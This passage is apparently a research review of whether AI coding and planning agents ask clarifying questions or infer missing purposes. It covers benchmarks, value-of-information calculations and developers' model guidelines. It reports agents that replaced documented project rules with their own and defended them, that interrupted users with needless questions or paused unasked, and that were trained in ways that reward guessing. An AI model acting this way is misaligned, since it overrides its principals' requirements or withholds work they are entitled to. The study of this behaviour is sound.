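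Liu and colleagues also required three models to investigate the project and write a plan before editing anything, and prompted them to ask the owner questions instead of making large assumptions. None completed more tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna's completion rate stayed at 3.1%, while Kimi-K3's fell from 21.9% to 17.2% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 25.0% to 21.9%. Those drops are only three and two tasks, so they mean little by themselves. The share of requirements met fell more clearly, by 13.5 points for Kimi-K3 and 11.3 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, though it rose 4.3 points for GPT-5.6-Luna. The models often stopped exploring too early, then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

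### Why the agents failed

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs in which the agent was supposed to treat the instruction as evidence, and assigned each failure one main cause.

| Main cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own and defended it | 25 |
| A test run by the agent displayed the fault, but the agent never fixed it | 21 |
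| The agent repaired the reported case and left the underlying rule unmet | 11 |
| The agent acted on the owner's mistaken belief when the records contradicted it | 10 |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| A repair broke a requirement that the work had already met | 4 |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same action | 24 |

Four small open models accounted for 14 of the 24 breakdowns, a disproportionate share. The first five causes, which cover 72 runs, involve mishandling evidence. In only five of those runs did the agent fail to run the deciding test, so telling agents to investigate more would probably not have made many of them succeed. In 21 runs, the proof was already on the agent's screen.

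The largest group of mistakes resembles the invented rule in the bicycle exercise. The agents had less excuse here, because the project contained the real rule. Ten agents made the opposite mistake and trusted the owner too much. An agent in the payment example would make the same mistake if it read the logs and still built the retry module as ordered.

### Whether the agents asked the owner

Liu and colleagues gave every agent outside the literal condition a tool for asking the owner questions, but they don't report how often the agents used it. Their abridged record of GPT-5.6-Luna's successful run on Marek's task contains experiments, edits and four submissions, but no questions to the owner. Their list of failures has no category for agents that should have asked.

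Asking questions was of limited use in TiGanEval, because the simulated owner answered from a partial understanding and otherwise replied "I do not know" and sent the agent back to the project. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents infer requirements when the user often can't supply them, and it can't show whether inferring is better than asking. HIL-BENCH has almost the opposite design: a person can supply the missing information, but the agent can't look it up. In ordinary work, an agent doesn't know in advance which of these situations it is in.

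The analysis of 100 coding sessions that found 56% of opening instructions incomplete also comes closest to measuring how many of the missing requirements an agent could infer. The sessions had about 17 user messages each and came from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between real users and coding agents. For sessions with incomplete opening instructions, annotators took every useful requirement that the user added later, ignoring messages such as "continue", and judged whether the agent could have inferred it beforehand. They concluded that the agent could have inferred 52% of these requirements.

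This figure overstates how much an agent could have inferred at the start, because the annotators knew how each session turned out and counted errors and results that appeared during the session as available evidence. But asking questions might not have recovered all of the remaining 48%, since some users may have thought of a requirement only when they saw what the agent had built. The analysis covers only coding and doesn't separate missing purposes from other omissions.

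### Purposes that leave no evidence, and questions users can't answer

Inference fails when only the requester knows the purpose. The manager's folder may contain only the contract. Worse, it may contain papers from last year's board meeting, which would lead even a careful agent to conclude that this year's summary is for the board when it is for a new employee. M R and colleagues note that people often leave out what seems obvious, and a purpose left out of the request for that reason is probably missing from the folder too.

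Pu and colleagues note that when an experiment deletes a detail from a request, an agent may still recover it by exploring its environment, such as by listing the contents of a folder. Their method changes only the prompt, so it doesn't control what an agent can learn from the files.

A model can't infer a purpose that nobody has decided on. For example, a director might ask for a warehouse dashboard without having decided whether it is for the shift leaders or for investors. No file contains the answer, but asking might make the director choose.

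Asking is limited by what the user knows. The shop owner can't explain what happens to a payment after a timeout. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes CLARITI, a model trained to ask questions that matter to a software task and that the user can probably answer. It asked all its questions before the work began and matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37%, with an average of 3.0 questions compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Asking more questions often didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

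According to Danilevsky, a doctor making a diagnosis knows what the patient is after even when the patient doesn't, while a search engine can't know this about its user. Doctors ask where it hurts, but they also order blood tests, because patients can't report their own blood count. An agent working on the shop's payments needs both methods too. It can learn from the logs that most timed-out payments went through, but only from the owner whether, when the logs are unclear, the shop would rather lose a sale or risk charging someone twice.

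## When a question is worth the interruption

An agent can learn some things only from its user, but each question makes the user stop, read and reply, and the work may have to wait for the answer. Pu and colleagues add that too many questions make users trust the agent less. A question is worth asking only if it improves the result enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

### How much an answer is worth

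Decision theorists measure the benefit with the *value of information*, which is how much better the expected result becomes if the agent gets an answer before it does the work. Subtracting the cost of asking gives the net value of the question:

net value = E[V(after the answer)] − V(now) − c.

V(now) is the expected value of the agent's best action given the information it already has. V(after the answer) is the same quantity once the agent has received a particular answer. E averages over the answers the user might give, weighted by their probability, and c is the penalty for asking. *Value of Information* (2026) bases a rule for agents on this formula. At each turn, the agent estimates the net value of every question it is considering and asks the one with the highest value, if that value is above zero. Otherwise, it continues with the task.

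A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the model does, so uncertainty alone is not enough reason to ask. A model that asks simply to reduce its uncertainty will ask which font a manager prefers if it does not know, even though the manager can change the font in seconds.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate how useful each answer would be before asking the question. On household planning tasks, it satisfied users' preferences 13 to 15% better than a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking a fifth as many questions. *Act or Clarify* (2026) uses a similar calculation to model how people choose between acting and asking, based on the regret they can expect from acting now.

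### The checkout test plan in numbers

The checkout test plan could have been for a release in two days, an audit, or the double charges. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for the release, 0.3 for the audit and 0.2 for the double charges. A plan that matches the purpose earns 100 points, a mismatched plan earns 30, and asking a question subtracts 5 points. All these numbers are invented.

A model that guesses will write the release plan, which is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 65 on average. A model that asks and gets an answer always writes the right plan and ends up with 100 − 5 = 95. The value of information is 100 − 65 = 35, and the net value of the question is 35 − 5 = 30.

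If p is the probability of the most likely purpose, guessing is worth 30 + 70p, while asking is worth 95 regardless of p. The two are equal when p is about 0.93, and above that the model should go ahead without asking. Looking for clues first can sometimes raise p above this threshold. For example, if the model finds a release calendar that raises p to 0.95, guessing is worth 96.5, which is more than the 95 for asking.

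The model could also write the release plan and state at the top that it assumed a release. Suppose the user spots a wrong assumption 60% of the time, and redoing the plan then counts as a loss of 20.

| Response | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Silent assumption | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 | 65 |
| Stated assumption | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30) | 80 |
| "What is the plan for?" | 100 − 5 | 95 |
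| "Is this for the release?" | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 30) − 5 | 81 |
| A question the user can't answer, then a silent assumption | 65 − 5 | 60 |

The yes-or-no question is much less useful than the open one because a "no" still leaves both the audit and the double charges as possibilities.

A question the user can't answer is worse than no question, because it interrupts the user and the model learns nothing. With these numbers, asking is better than making a silent assumption if there is at least a 14% chance of an answer. For asking to be better than stating an assumption, the chance has to be above 25%, provided that the model states its assumption when no answer comes. Stating an assumption is also less useful than this comparison implies, because a user who can't say what the plan is for probably won't notice that it assumes the wrong purpose.

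Other numbers can reverse the ranking. If the user is in a meeting and an interruption subtracts 25, asking is worth 75 and stating the assumption is the better choice. If the three plans overlap so much that a mismatched one is worth 90, guessing and asking are both worth 95. If a mismatched plan is worth −50 because it falsely reassures the team about the double charges, guessing is worth only 25.

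### Which gaps make a task fail

For real tasks, researchers have to estimate such numbers by experiment. In LHAW, Pu and colleagues had a language model divide complete requests into pieces of information and rate each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales. *Criticality* is how badly the task goes if the agent gets the piece wrong. *Guessability* is how easily the agent could work it out. They ranked the pieces by

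criticality × (1 − guessability).

A required output file name scores 1, because the task fails if the name is wrong and the agent can't work it out from the files. An essential input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 0.5.

Pu and colleagues then deleted one or two pieces from each request and ran agents several times on what remained. This produced 285 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (short jobs using online tools), TheAgentCompany (office work at a simulated software company) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software). They sorted the gaps by what happened in the trial runs. The table also gives two models' later results on MCP-Atlas, where a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

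| Class of gap | What happened in the trial runs | Claude Opus 4.5, without and with questions | GPT-5.2, without and with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run failed | 14%, 70% | 14%, 76% |
| Divergent | Some runs succeeded, and the results varied | 73%, 77% | 53%, 63% |
| Benign | Every run reached the same successful result | 90%, 100% | 95%, 85% |

The low scores on outcome-critical gaps are there by design, since Pu and colleagues chose those tasks because agents failed them. The more useful finding is where the answers helped. Being able to ask gained Opus 4.5 56 points on the outcome-critical gaps and no more than 10 on the others. (GPT-5.2's drop on the benign gaps is only two tasks out of 20.)

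The same gap in a request can be critical for one agent and harmless for another. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical tasks without using any answers. GPT-5.2 solved none that way, but 71% when it could ask questions.

Goal gaps greatly reduced the models' success rates. On MCP-Atlas, the five models solved 87 to 100% of the complete tasks. They solved 65 to 73% of the tasks with a goal gap when they could ask questions, and 35 to 48% when they couldn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, every model did worse with goal gaps than with any other kind of gap. Being able to ask raised GPT-5.2's score there by 26 points but didn't help Gemini 3 Flash, which never asked. The gains on TheAgentCompany ranged from almost nothing to 12 points.

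Some of the missing goals were easy to infer. One request no longer included the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, but it still named the attendance and salary files and asked for a spreadsheet with a "Total Earnings" column.

LHAW also leaves out the kind of gap that a missing purpose usually creates. Pu and colleagues discarded a deletion if every run ended in the same result and that result satisfied the request as written. For example, a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 might become a request to find all users, which an agent can fulfil perfectly. Similarly, if every run on the manager's request for a contract summary produced a similar, competent summary written for no particular reader, they would classify the request as a new task and drop it.

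### Needless questions

Pu and colleagues also had a judge model look for faults in the agents' questions. Among runs that contained a question, the judge flagged excessive or needless questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs and 8 to 22% of the other four models' runs. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of its MCP-Atlas runs, and each question raised its success rate less than half as much as the other models' questions raised theirs. The models that asked fewer needless questions were more likely to ask too little.

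Gain per question is a poor guide to how many questions an agent should ask, though. An agent can score high by asking only the most obvious question and skipping others that were also worth asking. Under the formula, it should keep asking as long as the benefit of the next answer outweighs the burden of the interruption.

One of the LHAW experiments allows a rough check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the MCP-Atlas tasks 300 times under each of several descriptions of the user. When the prompt described a busy executive to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, the model asked 124 questions, and its average score for partial progress was 16.7 points higher than without questions. When the prompt described a user waiting to help in a live session, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points.

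Averaged over the 300 runs, each question to the executive was worth about 40 points on a task scored out of 100. The 142 extra questions to the waiting user were worth about 19 points each, so they were still well worth asking if each question carries a 5-point penalty, as in the invented example.

Sonnet 4.5 also asked more often when the gap mattered more and when a question was less disruptive. It asked 0.99 questions per run when the gap was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the gap was benign and the user was the executive. This pattern is sensible, but the model still interrupted a busy person about once every five runs for information that agents in the trial runs had managed without.

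These agents were strongly encouraged to ask questions. Their instructions stated that the task might lack critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. The simulated user also showed no impatience with their questions. The results are therefore better evidence of how much answers help than of how often agents ask in ordinary use.

### Whether agents ask about the facts that matter

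LHAW shows whether tasks go better when an agent can ask, but not the exact value of any particular fact. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures that value using planning problems that a computer can solve. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 tasks, such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and blending ingredients. The agent gets a request and some records. An *operator*, played by a person or a language model, has facts that are missing from the records, such as that a van must be back early today.

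Each plan has a loss between 0 and 1. The best possible plan has a loss of 0, and a plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. In between, the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one. Tang and colleagues then compute the *regret* of not knowing a fact:

regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact doesn't hold, loss if it does).

Regret is the most the agent can lose if it never learns whether the fact holds and picks the safest plan. If one plan is best either way, regret is zero and the agent has no reason to ask. Regret resembles the value of information but measures the worst case instead of the average, so it needs no probabilities. It also leaves out the burden of asking.

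Bad news isn't always useful, as the example of a sweet factory shows. The prices of glucose syrup and maltose have both changed, and the factory's best possible profit is now $2,800. With the old syrup price, it would have been $3,250. But the best blend is the same at either syrup price, so the manager loses nothing by not knowing about that change. The change in the maltose price does alter the best blend, and not knowing about it has a regret of 0.093.

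The regret from not knowing a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task with two vehicles that take people door to door, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40. Not knowing this has a regret of 0.353 if the agent has only the records, but 0.007 once it knows everything else. For a 25-minute limit on each ride, the regret instead rises from 0 to 0.141. The answer to one question can therefore change whether another is worth asking.

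Tang and colleagues added *twins* to test whether agents can tell the difference. Twins are facts that sound just as important but don't change the best plan, such as vehicle 2 having to be back by 10:40. The table shows how many facts of each kind the agents had learned before they submitted their first plan.

| Model | Facts that change the plan | Twins | Facts that change the plan, 17 large tasks | Twins, 17 large tasks | First plan impossible to carry out |
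|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 37% | 39% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 26% | 27% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 31% | 33% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% | – | – | 98% |

The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of those that didn't. Each model did each task once, so the smallest differences could be chance. The difference disappeared on the 17 large tasks, even though GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task there. When the agents had all the facts from the start, only 5 to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, so they could mostly do the planning itself.

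In Ask2Decide, the operator answered only questions about a specific thing, such as a named vehicle, because otherwise the agent could collect every fact by asking whether there were any other constraints. A real dispatcher would probably answer that question, so the rule made asking harder than it would be at work. "What is this plan for?" is equally broad, so Ask2Decide doesn't show whether models would think to ask it. Few of its hidden facts concern the goal, and only 9% of them change what the plan should optimise.

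### Whether a late answer still helps

A good argument for guessing first is that a model can produce a draft quickly and the user can then correct it, but this depends on how easily an agent recovers from a wrong start. In the worked example, if the user notices every wrong assumption, stating an assumption beats asking only when the penalty for redoing the plan is below 10. Even with no penalty, the user has to notice at least 86% of the wrong assumptions.

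In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on 84 of the LHAW tasks. They gave the agent the missing information partway through the task, in a message beginning with words like "By the way". The agent could not ask for it. They set the timing of the message as a percentage of the steps the same model needed with complete instructions. The table shows the percentage of tasks with a missing goal that agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

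| When the agent learned the goal | MCP-Atlas | SWE-Bench Pro | TheAgentCompany |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 83% | 20% |
| At 10% | 78% | 86% | 11% |
| At 30% | 50% | 81% | 8% |
| At 50% | 44% | 67% | 10% |
| At 70% | 39% | 81% | 8% |
| At 90% | 39% | 71% | 12% |
| Never | 40% | 46% | 12% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work. This roughly holds for MCP-Atlas, where about a quarter of the benefit was left at the 30% mark. In one of those tasks, the user wanted data as CSV, which spreadsheets read directly, but the three models started producing JSON, a format meant for programs. When they learned halfway through that the user wanted CSV, two of them had to throw away several steps. When they learned it at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

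The conclusion doesn't hold for SWE-Bench Pro, where even a very late answer raised success from 46% to 71%. Code may be easier to repair, because an agent can change a few lines and run the tests again. But part of the pattern comes from the experiment's design, because some of these tasks take only one step and the agent got the message after that step in every timing condition. On TheAgentCompany, the agents did so badly even with full instructions that timing could hardly matter. All of these samples are small, with 18 combinations of task and model on MCP-Atlas and 21 on SWE-Bench Pro.

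Gulati and colleagues explain the losses with a simple bound. If VOI(t) is the value of an answer at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information, then

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t)).

In the checkout example, an answer worth 35 at the start would be worth at most 17.5 once half of the agent's actions depended on the purpose. The bound assumes that nobody can undo those actions. That is reasonable for a sent email or a payment, but the model can rewrite a test plan.

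An agent may also waste work before it gets the answer. On MCP-Atlas, 38% of the steps taken before a message at the 10% mark did not appear in the runs with complete instructions, and the share rose to 53% at the 90% mark. On TheAgentCompany, it rose from zero to 22%. These figures are upper limits on the wasted work, because the agent may learn something useful by exploring the files.

Agents don't seem to ask early on their own. In 300 further sessions on TheAgentCompany, the instructions again mentioned that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Waiting can make sense when the question is about a detail the agent discovers only while working, like most of the blockers in HIL-BENCH. It makes less sense when the question is about the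 task's purpose, because the user often knows that before the work begins.

### Corrections within one conversation

Models that receive missing information later do worse than models that had it from the start when their earlier attempt is still in the conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. One instruction is a math problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will say three hours. A later message adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which makes the right answer five hours.

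Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model received it all at once. Models kept 95% of their performance when they got all the pieces as a list in one message, so the splitting itself did little harm. The drop appeared even when the instruction came in just two parts. The models' best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled, so spreading the instruction over several messages mainly made the models less reliable.

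Laban and colleagues attribute the problem partly to models answering too early, filling the gaps with assumptions and then relying on their own wrong answers. They also tested a remedy in which the user repeats every piece of the request in a final message.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message, new conversation | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
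| One piece at a time, then all pieces repeated | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In the last row, the final message contained everything the model needed, but the scores were still 14 and 18 points below those in a new conversation. The earlier exchange must have lowered the scores. A user who discovers that a plan rests on the wrong purpose may therefore do better to start a new conversation with a full request than to correct the model in the old one.

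The result may not count against clarifying questions. A question and its answer also spread the information over two messages, but a model that asks before attempting the task has no wrong answer of its own to rely on.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports drops of at least 31% before extra training, which recovered most of the loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) also finds a drop on questions that require combining several facts, even when the model could look up documents.

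Researchers disagree about what causes the drop. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are capable enough but misunderstand what the user intends. A method aimed at that misunderstanding reduced the drop. Whatever the cause, a later correction takes the user's time and can also make the model's work worse. The experiments cover only missing details, because the first message always contained the overall request. If the user states the purpose late, much more of the work could change.

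### How people respond to a wrong plan

A correction also depends on what the user says. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. The participants could see the hidden facts and a check of each plan. When the plan was wrong, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact needed to correct it. A standard simulated user left out the fact in 7% of its replies.

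A manager who reads "This plan assumes a release" in the checkout plan might likewise reply only that it doesn't, leaving the model to choose between the audit and the double charges. If 43% of corrections were like this, and the model then guessed the audit, stating the assumption would be worth about 76 instead of 80, a small loss. The brief replies did little harm in the experiment either. After up to two revisions, 7.6% of the final plans made with people were impossible to carry out, compared with 6.1% of those made with the standard simulated user.

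Those sessions did not include the 17 large tasks. For the full benchmark, Tang and colleagues used a simulated operator that left out the correcting fact about as often as people did. On the large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss was 0.88 for its first plan and still 0.82 after revisions. Tang and colleagues suggest that feedback does little when the problem itself is too hard. That could explain the result for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose loss was 0.59 even with all the facts, but not the result for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose loss was only 0.07 when it had the facts from the start.

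## How training, developers' rules and tools shape the habit

Asking a question early often saves more work than it creates, yet for years models tended to guess instead. Some researchers trace this tendency to how developers train models to be helpful. Developers also write rules about when their models should ask, and the products built around a model can make asking easy, awkward or impossible.

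### How rating single replies can discourage questions

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then usually adjust it with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In the common form, the model writes two replies to the same request and a human rater picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies raters will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its replies get higher predicted ratings.

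Suppose a rater compares two replies to the request for a checkout test plan. One is a complete plan for a release, and the other is the question "What is the plan for?" In the earlier worked example, asking was worth 95 points and guessing 65. But the rater sees neither the user's answer nor the plan that would follow it. The rater will probably choose the complete plan, because the question alone hasn't produced one. After enough choices like this, the reward model gives questions low scores and the language model learns to avoid them.

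The rater also has to imagine what the user wanted. A rater who, like the model, thinks first of a release will judge the plan to be worth 100 and see no gap.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, set out this argument formally. They treat a conversation as a series of decisions by a chatbot that knows only part of what the user wants. Let θ stand for what the user wants, q for the opening request, a for a reply by the chatbot and o for a follow-up message from the user. A policy π is the rule by which the chatbot chooses its replies, and U measures how useful the conversation is to the user. The best policy is

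π* = argmax over π of E[U(θ, q, [a, o]*, a)],

where [a, o]* is the exchange so far and E averages over users and their requests. RLHF, in their description, looks for something else:

π_RLHF = argmax over π of E_lab[U(θ, q, a)].

The second formula no longer includes the exchange, so a question earns no credit for the better reply it makes possible. The label "lab" means the average covers requests and preferences as raters see them, which may differ from those of real users. Herlihy and colleagues cite earlier evidence that raters like longer, more detailed answers than users do. A long answer that covers every possibility may look thorough to a rater, but a user has to spend time reading it.

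### What GPT-4 did with vague requests

Herlihy and colleagues used a model to label 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. More than 23% lacked essential information. For example, one person asked for places to park "near 72nd St" without naming a city.

They then sorted GPT-4's replies by type. If someone asks whether an outfit is right for tonight's event, a chatbot can answer directly by saying yes. It can *hedge* with a long answer that covers many dress codes, fabrics and colours. It can *clarify* by asking up to three questions, such as what the user is wearing and what the dress code is, or *interrogate* by asking more than three. GPT-4 answered directly far more often than it did anything else, even when the request lacked essential information.

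To see whether this was a mistake, they ran a two-step test with requests for film recommendations. Each simulated user had up to four conditions in mind but revealed only some at first. The score was the share of conditions that the recommended films met. Replies that asked questions scored zero at the first step because they recommended no films, but they led to better recommendations at the second. The advantage was largest when the user had revealed at most one condition. Hedging did worse than answering directly because many of the films on the longer lists were irrelevant. Questions were also the shortest replies, while direct answers were the longest when requests were vaguest.

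GPT-4 could ask useful questions when told to. An instruction to consider whether it had enough information changed little. Telling it to ask about important factors the user hadn't specified, and otherwise to answer directly, improved its recommendations for the vaguest requests and made little difference for complete ones. Herlihy and colleagues also tried choosing the type of reply by finding the five most similar past requests and using the type that had led to the best final recommendations. This did slightly better still, which fits their argument that the whole conversation should be scored.

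These experiments show that GPT-4 had the habit and that the habit lowered its scores in this setting. They don't show that RLHF caused the habit, because they changed GPT-4's instructions but not its training. Herlihy and colleagues call that explanation a conjecture. GPT-4 might have acquired the habit earlier, from documents in which an answer normally follows a question. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same requests, one with ratings of first replies and the other with ratings of complete conversations, and then compare how many questions each asks.

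Trinh and colleagues used rewards to change how a Qwen model asks questions. Their result makes the conjecture more plausible, but it doesn't show which rewards, if any, produced the habit in GPT-4.

### Automatic grading and lucky guesses

Besides using human ratings, developers now train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks that a program can grade, such as repairing code until it passes a set of tests. Often nobody plays the user in these tasks, so an agent that stops to ask gets no reply, submits no work and scores 0. An agent that guesses right with probability p scores p on average, which is more than 0 however small p is.

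AM-Bench is a test rather than a training method, but it also scored stopping to ask as a failure. A developer who trained agents for that score would teach them to guess. A wrong guess also scores no worse than a question, even though it can do more harm, such as charging a shop's customers twice.

Some benchmarks favour guessing even more, because they count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. If each guess has a probability p = 0.3 of being right and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A user who delegates the task once has a 30% chance of getting a right guess.

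This argument is about incentives, and outsiders can't see how strongly it applies to commercial models. Fine-tuning on recorded work may add to the problem, since Liu and colleagues found it can make agents rely less on the task they were given. In principle, a fairly clear remedy for the scoring problem is to include someone who can answer the agent's questions and to give the agent credit for what the answers make possible.

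### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 27, 2025 version lists misunderstanding the task as one source of risk, giving the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). The assistant is supposed to work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate."

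OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that models taking more consequential actions must understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgment where instructions don't cover the situation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old. The list of risks that contained the advice on clarifying questions has changed, and a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions now covers the subject. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, a model that faces an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can. It should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer a safer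 alternative as needed.

The new Spec also limits how much a model should infer about what users want. It warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail people in cases they didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. A prediction of what a user would decide after reflection does not count as the user's decision.

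Two news sites describe some of the worked examples. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the job offers below, and Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes the others.

| Situation | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| The user wants a marketing plan for a restaurant group discussed in earlier chats | Use the names of its three restaurants without asking which company the user means |
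| The user is comparing job offers and once mentioned wanting predictable hours | Use that priority, but make the assumption visible and easy to correct |
| The user once asked for help resisting impulsive orders of sweets, and now orders a chocolate fondant | Ask one simple question, then order it if the user confirms |
| The same user orders cupcakes for a child's class | Order them without asking |
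| The user wants a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline exempts only bereaved travellers | Invent no death in the family, admit failure, and ask whether the user will pay |

The model can use context without saying so for the restaurants, where it can hardly be wrong, but it should state its assumption about the job offers because priorities change. It should ask about the fondant because the user's two requests conflict. These distinctions are sensible, but in most cases the user has already supplied the decisive fact. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

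The manager's contract summary is a harder case. If no earlier chat mentions the board or the new employee, the model has no evidence of which one the summary is for, and it can't cover both possibilities well in two pages. Advice to cover every reading also risks the long, hedged answers that did badly in the film experiment. The general principles probably favour asking or stating an assumption here, though they leave the choice to the model's judgment.

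According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the Spec. When OpenAI evaluated its later GPT-5 models against an earlier version, their compliance rates were in the mid-to-high 80 percent range. Those rates cover every kind of text-only guidance, so they are weak evidence about clarifying questions, and they exclude work by agents.

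Anthropic writes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's Spec relies more on principles and rules of action.

### From too few questions to unwanted pauses

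OpenAI's recent models may have moved somewhat towards asking. *OpenAI가 공개한 GPT-6 Astra 공식 활용 가이드* (Park, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, summarises the guide that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to be a more collaborative colleague. According to the guide, it fills routine gaps from context and asks a focused question only when the answer could change the result, which is close to the value-of-information rule. The guide also warns developers that, as a side effect, the model may stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on, and it offers three prompts to counter this.

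This is the developer's own description, not a count of questions the model asked. But it fits GPT-6 Astra's large lead over the older GPT-5.6-Sol on HiL-Bench, although a more capable model might score higher for other reasons. If the description is right, the 2024 account of training explains less about current models than about GPT-4.

The next guide, for GPT-6.2 Astra, has similar advice. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that this model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. In a chat, confirming takes the user a few seconds. But if a company leaves an agent to work overnight and it pauses at 11 p.m., nothing may be done by morning.

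For such unattended work, OpenAI advises developers to specify the outcome they want and which decisions need a person. Its suggested prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. They tell it to stop and ask only if the scope of the task changes substantially, if it is blocked, or if the user has to make a decision, and to check before doing anything destructive or irreversible.

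Under these rules, an agent would probably write the checkout plan for a release and state that assumption at the top, because a plan is easy to replace. That is reasonable if somebody reads the first line in the morning. But replacing the plan will not undo the mistake if a team has already relied on it, seen every test pass and released the service. The rules therefore depend heavily on the instruction to state assumptions, and developers who copy only the instruction to carry on will get agents that make assumptions without stating them.

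### Tools for asking during the work

Newer tools reduce the need to choose between stopping and guessing. Search Engine Journal describes an asynchronous question tool that lets GPT-6.2 ask the user a question and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. An agent writing the checkout plan could ask what the plan is for, then read the payment code and list recent changes while it waits. It should not get much further, since the purpose affects nearly every choice in the plan. The tool is most useful when the missing detail affects only one part of the job.

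A model doesn't come with a tool for asking the user questions, so the developer of each application has to define one and show the questions to the user. Without one, a model may have no good way to ask, whatever its training, as in some of the coding tools that Trinh, Luu and colleagues tested.

Users can also add information without being asked. Park describes *mid-turn steering*, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-6 Astra. While the model is working, the user can add a requirement, such as keeping a project small enough for one developer to finish in two weeks. The system completes the item in progress, keeps the finished work and continues with the new instruction. Its immediate confirmation means only that the message is in the queue. Steering saves the user from waiting for a complete but useless result, but the user has to realise that the model needs the information. Someone who left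 out the purpose because it seemed obvious may not realise this.

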